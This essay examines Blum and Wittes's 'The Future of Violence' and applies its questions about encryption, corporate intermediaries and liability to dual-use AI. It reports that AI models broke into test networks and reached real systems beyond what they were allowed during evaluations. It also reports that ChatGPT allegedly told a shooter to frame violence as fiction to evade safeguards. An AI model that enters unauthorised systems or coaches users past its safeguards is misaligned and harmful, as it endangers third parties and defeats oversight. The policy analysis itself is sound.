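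Wittes replied that technology companies add complicated features all the time and manage the risk. In *Five Hard Encryption Questions* (2015) he pointed out that Google read Gmail messages to choose advertisements, yet did not call Gmail insecure. He suspected that some technologists were simply defining cooperation with a lawful warrant as a security flaw.

Later events support the technologists, at least on the danger of building in access. A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into several of those companies and copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders. The break-ins show a foreign state going after access that a government had required for itself, though they don't prove that nobody could design a safer system. The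 dispute has since extended to stored data. Susan Landau, who had worked on the 2015 report, and her co-authors Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin argue in *The U.K.'s Plan for Electronic Eavesdropping Poses Cybersecurity Risks* that British access to encrypted cloud backups could let adversaries in too.

Wizner recalled that a Yahoo executive had asked the NSA's director what the company should do when China presented its own warrant. Wittes thought critics invoked China too freely, because it can make such demands whatever America does. But he conceded that if the United States requires companies to be able to unlock messages, it cannot object in principle when China requires the same. He also worried that the most dangerous users would move to foreign services such as Telegram, so the FBI would be better able to monitor careless criminals but less able to monitor terrorists.

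The four conditions do not settle this dispute. When the police read one suspect's messages under a warrant, they target an individual and investigate a crime, so the practice fails the first two conditions. It may still be justified, since courts have long issued warrants for homes and telephones. But the justification has to come from the ordinary law of searches, which may not reach far enough. As Wittes himself noted, the Fourth Amendment limits what officials may search and does not entitle them to control how people make locks.

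Wittes came to oppose a legal mandate for the time being. He wanted the government to fund public research into whether secure access was possible, and he was interested in letting victims sue. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse had described a kidnapped girl whose locked phone might hold clues to finding her, and complained that companies profited from encryption while families suffered the harm. In *Civil Liability for End-to-End Encryption*, Bedell and Wittes (2015) examined whether the makers of encrypted devices might be liable.

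The question became practical in March 2026, when a New Mexico jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, liable for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, as Raghavan, Ferraro and colleagues (2026) report in *The Next Saga in the End-to-End Encryption Debate*. The state treated encryption as a design choice that enabled harm and asked the court for changes that would protect minors from encrypted messages. Schneier on Security's *New Mexico’s Meta Ruling and Encryption* (2026) includes the objection that such changes could make everyone's messages less secure, including those of people hiding from stalkers and violent partners. Whitehouse's account of private profits and public costs leaves out these people, who also benefit from encryption. A lawsuit can also produce much the same result as the mandate Wittes wanted to postpone, without a vote in Congress or the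 research he asked for.

### Companies in the social contract

At the launch, an employee of the web security company Cloudflare asked about pressure on companies to monitor their customers. Wittes answered that governments used to provide security themselves, mostly by regulating individuals, but now increasingly regulate the companies through which people act. Governments can require these intermediaries to watch, refuse or report customers. Wittes thinks these companies, some of them foreign, have become parties to Hobbes's social contract.

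His example was the Deepwater Horizon spill, where BP did the work and the government, he said, acted like judges scoring an ice-skating contest. This understates the government's role, since the Coast Guard oversaw the response and federal law made BP responsible for the cost of the clean-up. But because the state gave orders and a company carried them out, the spill is a better example of regulation through an intermediary than his description suggests.

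Wittes's other example was Cloudflare itself. The attacks on Lawfare were too small to interest the police, so he hired Cloudflare, which he compared to a bodyguard. He was grateful to the company but bitterly resented having to pay it.

Unlike BP, which was acting under a legal duty, Cloudflare was selling a service, and a seller can usually choose its customers. In 2017 Cloudflare stopped protecting the neo-Nazi website the Daily Stormer. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, defended the decision but said that nobody should have that power. His concern also applies to calling such a company a party to the social contract, because voters can remove a government that fails to protect them but have no similar power over Cloudflare.

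Companies also answer to many governments at once, and Blum gave bribery as an example. France used to let its companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes, which put American companies at a disadvantage once Congress had banned them from paying such bribes. The United States therefore extended its law to foreigners with very slight American connections, such as a cheque that cleared through an American bank. Blum expects more such laws, and companies will face the Yahoo executive's question about China more often as a result.

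### Cars, guns and software

Wittes's comparison of cars and guns also shows how much choice a state has in regulating a technology that is both useful and dangerous. A state can take away a driver's licence, and it requires cars to be registered, insured and marked with a number that people can read from a distance. Drivers are liable for the damage they do. Federal law requires no licence, registration or insurance for ordinary firearms, though some states have their own rules. Since 2005 a federal statute has shielded gunmakers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products.

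How freely people may own a technology depends on more than whether it has good uses. The rules for cars, though attractive as a model, work because cars are large, visible and confined to roads that the state controls. Malicious software has no visible mark identifying its owner, and its author may live in another country. Requiring a licence would burden honest programmers and barely hinder a hacker like Luis Mijangos.

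This may be why Blum and Wittes turn to manufacturers. Urban describes two of their proposals in her review for American University. One would require companies that make or distribute computer, biotech and robotic components to build in safety features, much as carmakers must fit airbags. The other would set liability standards for software, so that manufacturers as well as users bear the risk.

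Airbags are an imperfect model, because they protect people from accidents and few drivers want to disable them. A drone's maker can program it to stay away from stadiums, but an attacker will want to remove that restriction. Built-in limits will therefore work best against careless people and amateurs. Software liability looks more promising, since it puts the cost of a flaw on the company best able to fix it. But one plaintiff might sue a messaging company because hackers could read her messages, and another might sue because the police could not. Unless legislators decide which of these counts as a defect, juries will have to decide case by case.

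Reviewers disagree about whether proposals like these amount to a programme. Pringle, in his review of *The Future of Violence*, found "specific recommendations" and "practical solutions", while the Stanford Social Innovation Review's reviewer found nothing concrete. Austin thought Blum and Wittes had set out options without recommending any, though he called some of them controversial and disagreed with many. Urban found definite proposals, but she thought they relied too much on legislation and wanted more about bodies such as Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare organisation. Austin's description seems the fairest, because Blum and Wittes name the tools and say why a state might want them, but a legislator would still have to decide how safe a product must be and who pays when it fails.

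### Where private defence fails

Galston warned that private security can weaken public security. In parts of Latin America, he said, the rich and powerful rely almost entirely on bodyguards and what amount to private militias, and so care less and less about the protection everyone else gets. Something similar could happen online. Wittes had a company to turn to when the police weren't interested, but a blogger in the audience described a pile of ruined computers and a long search for an agency that would investigate. If the most influential people can pay to avoid that search, the state will face less pressure to help everyone else.

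Blum agreed with Galston and also warned of vigilantes. Her example was the response to OxOmar, the hacker who posted the details of Israeli credit card holders. She dated his attack to December 2011, although the stolen details became public only in early January 2012. He or his group also attacked the websites of an airline and the Israeli stock exchange. It was unclear whether or how the Israeli government could respond, so Israeli hackers took action themselves against Saudis who had nothing to do with OxOmar.

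The Israeli hackers had the skill to strike back but did not know whom to strike, the problem of concealment that Blum had described in her essay on the robot spider. A government faces the same uncertainty, but it can wait for evidence, ask another government for help and answer to a court if it gets the wrong person. The hackers chose their targets by nationality, and a Saudi they harmed had no more protection from them than the Israeli cardholders had from OxOmar.

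## The same questions about dual-use AI

An AI model that can find flaws in software can help a company repair them or help a criminal break in. AI researchers call an ability with both beneficial and harmful uses a dual-use capability. Governments and AI companies are now arguing about who should have these capabilities and who should watch how people use them. Blum and Wittes asked much the same questions about computers, biotechnology and robots in 2015. The two problems are closely similar, but their work is not known to have influenced the AI debate.

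The philosopher Nick Bostrom covers some of the same ground in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, which is nearly the same scenario that Wittes took from James Fearon. Bostrom's reference list does not include *The Future of Violence*. Phil Torres's Nautilus article starts from the book but is about crime that uses biotechnology, nanotechnology and computers. The recent articles that Harvard Law School lists for Blum are about international law. The closest to the book, a 2022 article with John Goldberg, discusses the doctrine that a state may use force in a country that is "unable or unwilling" to stop attackers based there.

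Bostrom's paper clarifies Blum and Wittes's dispute with their critics. He assumes that a few people, whom he calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if it meant great personal loss. Jim Harper's reply that most people are nice does not settle the matter if a handful can do enough damage. How many people that would take depends on how destructive a technology is and how easy it is to use, and there is now some evidence about how easy AI is to use.

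### How much skill AI can supply

Wittes said catastrophic attacks had been rare partly because attackers lacked technical skill. In hacking, AI models can now supply much of that skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), these two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median cost was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model also cut the median time from about 43 hours to 15.

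But although the network ran automated protection software, no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no real users. The test may understate the danger in other ways, because a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is what matters most for Blum and Wittes's argument.

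In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports testing the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

Criminals are already using AI, though so far in less striking ways. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen. Some attackers used software designed for testing defences. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without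 fundamentally changing their goals. This fits Wittes's view that attackers repeat what works. It gives less support to Blum's view that technology adds new attackers, although falling prices may yet attract more.

Some evidence also supports Harper's claim that defences follow closely behind dangers. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, at the start of November, experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. But another NCSC official, Dave Chismon, expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term. An attacker can use an unreliable AI system against somebody else's network, whereas a hospital can't take that risk with its own.

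Some of the recent intrusions had no attacker in the usual sense. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Blum and Wittes worried about people who gain new powers, but the good nature of most people and the threat of punishment offer little protection against an intrusion that nobody intended.

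The evidence from biology is more reassuring, but older. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Only 5.2 per cent of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

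These percentages represent four people and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were also compatible with no effect. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The trial provides no evidence about later models, or about trained insiders such as Bruce Ivins, the prime suspect in the anthrax attacks.

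The evidence that AI can replace skill is strong for hacking, where victims can often recover, but much weaker for engineered germs. The hacking results support Blum and Wittes's account of how power is spreading, but not yet the most frightening version of it.

### AI companies as gatekeepers

Most people use the strongest models through the developer's own computers. The developer can see each request and refuse it, so it is an intermediary in Blum and Wittes's sense. Its role matters more as models improve. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. If a model can do that, the public's safety depends partly on how well OpenAI controls what its customers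 do.

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would probably succeed at least once. OpenAI therefore has to notice who keeps trying. It applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher risk and monitors more of what those users write.

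In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic announced safeguards for Claude Fable 5 that send some risky requests to a weaker model, which is milder than refusing them. If the system mistakes a student for a hacker, the student gets a poorer answer instead of none. The restriction is also harder to remove than a drone's flight limits, because the user never possesses the model.

A company can also delay general access. Anthropic withheld an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. William Galston's warning about private security seems to apply, since a company is choosing whom to protect first. However, a repaired flaw protects everyone who installs the update, whereas a bodyguard protects only his client. Delaying release gives defenders only a short head start.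 A month after the launch, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos could complete a simulated attack that no model had completed before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). By December, two models from a rival company had beaten a harder network.

Account bans offer a way to act against attackers in other countries, a problem that Blum thought international law had left unsettled. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Iranian operators had invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. OpenAI could ban the accounts without any state extraditing anyone or deciding which country had jurisdiction. If a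 hacker like OxOmar relied on a hosted model, its developer could cut him off whether he was in Mexico or Saudi Arabia. He might still return under another name or buy access from the kind of illegal resellers the NCSC mentions.

### Scanning conversations

To find such people, a company has to examine what its customers write. Wittes's four conditions require platform surveillance to cover the whole platform, prevent harm, treat users alike, and fit a threat the public believes in. An automatic scan of all conversations seems to meet the first condition, but the surveillance becomes more personal once the company rates an account as dangerous. Wittes allows officials to follow up an alarm, but a risk rating may last much longer than a bag search, and affects what the customer can do afterwards.

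It is also hard to reconcile with the requirement to treat users alike. OpenAI says the model can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Wittes allows extra attention to high-risk users, so the practice may be defensible if the flags are accurate. But a security researcher and a criminal ask many of the same questions. A researcher who is wrongly flagged may lose a tool for repairing software and needs some way to appeal.

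Refusing a request is clearly prevention, but a stored conversation can also help investigators. A rule limiting how long companies keep conversations that show no sign of danger would bring storage closer to meeting Wittes's second condition, though it would make gradual misuse harder to detect.

Whether the intrusion fits the threat depends on what the company is looking for. AISI's results are a good reason to examine requests for help with breaking into networks, but a poor reason to examine somebody's questions about an illness or a marriage. Yet software has to process a conversation before it can classify it as harmless, and a scan for dangerous intentions has to interpret the words, unlike a test for anthrax spores. Many people ask chatbots the kinds of questions that Wittes and Jodie Liu found people typing into Google, and they often give the chatbot far more detail.

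Blum and Wittes's comparison with credit cards doesn't settle the matter either, because an AI company that scans for misuse is mostly protecting other people from its customers. Customers may still accept scanning, as passengers accept airport screening, but they need to know that it happens and trust that the company looks only for serious harm.

The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches and generally does not apply to a company that searches its own service on its own initiative. Customers can leave, but the company's managers may change the rules without asking them. Blum trusted democratic governments partly because they are more accountable than private actors, so her argument implies that an AI company needs closer outside supervision than a government agency does.

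### When the company calls the police

False alarms matter most when the company gives a user's name to the police. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning a murder. A scanner that catches 99 of the planners and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000 will flag about 10,000 innocent people. About one in a hundred flagged people would be planning a murder. Police who visited everyone on the list would prevent some murders and frighten thousands of people who had done nothing.

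Fiction makes this harder. In February 2026 an attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, including five pupils at the local secondary school. The American magazine Mother Jones later published an account of what it says were the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, but The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine does not disclose its sources. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) says that, by the magazine's account, ChatGPT advised the attacker to present violent scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) says that OpenAI faces several lawsuits over its role. If the magazine is right, the company can't assume a conversation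 is harmless just because the violence in it is part of a story. But crime novelists write violent stories too, so a violent story isn't enough reason to call the police either.

Human review before any report would reduce mistakes, but it would also let a stranger read the conversation. Bostrom suggests an arrangement for a future system of wearable cameras in which software would send anonymous footage of suspicious activity to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities would get the original only if at least ten of them thought it deserved investigation. Something similar might work for chatbots, although a long conversation is hard to make anonymous.

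A duty to report would also change the company's legal position. American law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it. If Congress ordered AI companies to scan every conversation for crime, courts might treat them as agents of the government and apply the Fourth Amendment. This matters for Blum and Wittes, who want the state to act through companies. As long as reporting is voluntary, police can receive private conversations that they would have needed a warrant to search.

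### What Congress might require

Several proposals in the United States, none of them law as of 4 December 2026, would use tools like those in the book. The AI policy publication Transformer compares the proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

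Prior approval of an AI model is more like the safety standards a car must meet before it can be sold than like a driver's licence. This helps privacy because the government examines the product rather than its users. But a regulator can't approve a model's ability to repair software and forbid its ability to attack software if they are the same ability. The regulator would probably approve the model on condition that the developer controls misuse, which would give the developer more reason to watch its customers.

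The draft's liability rule fits the summer's accidents, in which models reached real systems they were not supposed to enter. It fits less well when a hacker like Luis Mijangos uses a model, because a model that follows his instructions is doing what its user intended. Legislators would have to decide whether a developer is also responsible when its model fails to refuse him. If developers were responsible for every such failure, their models might refuse honest researchers as well.

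Evaluators inside the companies could judge how dangerous an unreleased model is, which customers and voters can't do. They would help address concerns about surveillance only if they could also examine whom a company flags, how often those flags are wrong and what it tells the police. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't start for 18 months, a long time given how much AI's ability to break into networks changed between April and December.

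### Models with no intermediary

All these controls depend on somebody standing between the user and the model, but with open-weight models nobody does. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can then download the model, run it privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer can't see what people ask, ban them or take the model back. Even an encrypted messaging service has more control than this, because it usually knows who its users are and can close their accounts.

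Attackers already take advantage of this. The NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models". In its tests during 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and it later found that the gap had narrowed. AISI warns that these results don't predict whether open models will match the jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But if the 6-to-10-month gap held, people could run an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards during 2027. Restricted access would then have given defenders several months to repair their systems, a valuable but temporary advantage.

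Prior approval could stop an American developer from publishing dangerous weights, but not a developer in China, where several of the leading open models come from. Liability might also discourage publication, because a developer that can't monitor its users can't reduce the risk after releasing the model.

There is a good case for using open models for defence. A hospital can examine its own systems without sending their weaknesses to an outside company, and a researcher whom OpenAI has wrongly flagged can keep working. Small organisations can use an open model without a place in a programme like Project Glasswing. No one reads the users' conversations, so an open model is the better choice for people who fear the company or a government that might demand its records. Blum and Wittes expected defence to spread among many actors, and those actors need tools of their own. In 2024 the US Commerce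 Department's telecommunications agency advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to monitor the risks.

That case is strongest for abilities that defenders have had time to prepare for. It is weaker for new attack abilities, because criminals can use them the day they appear, while hospitals and small businesses may take months to install updates. A delay between restricted and open release would give these defenders some of that time, but only if no other developer openly releases the same ability first.

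In biology, an intermediary may remain even when the model is open, because someone who wants to make a virus still needs physical materials. Bostrom proposes that a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA, so that nobody else has to be allowed a machine for making it. These suppliers could refuse a dangerous order without reading anyone's conversations. Hacking has no equivalent supplier, so the remaining defence is mostly the security of the systems under attack.
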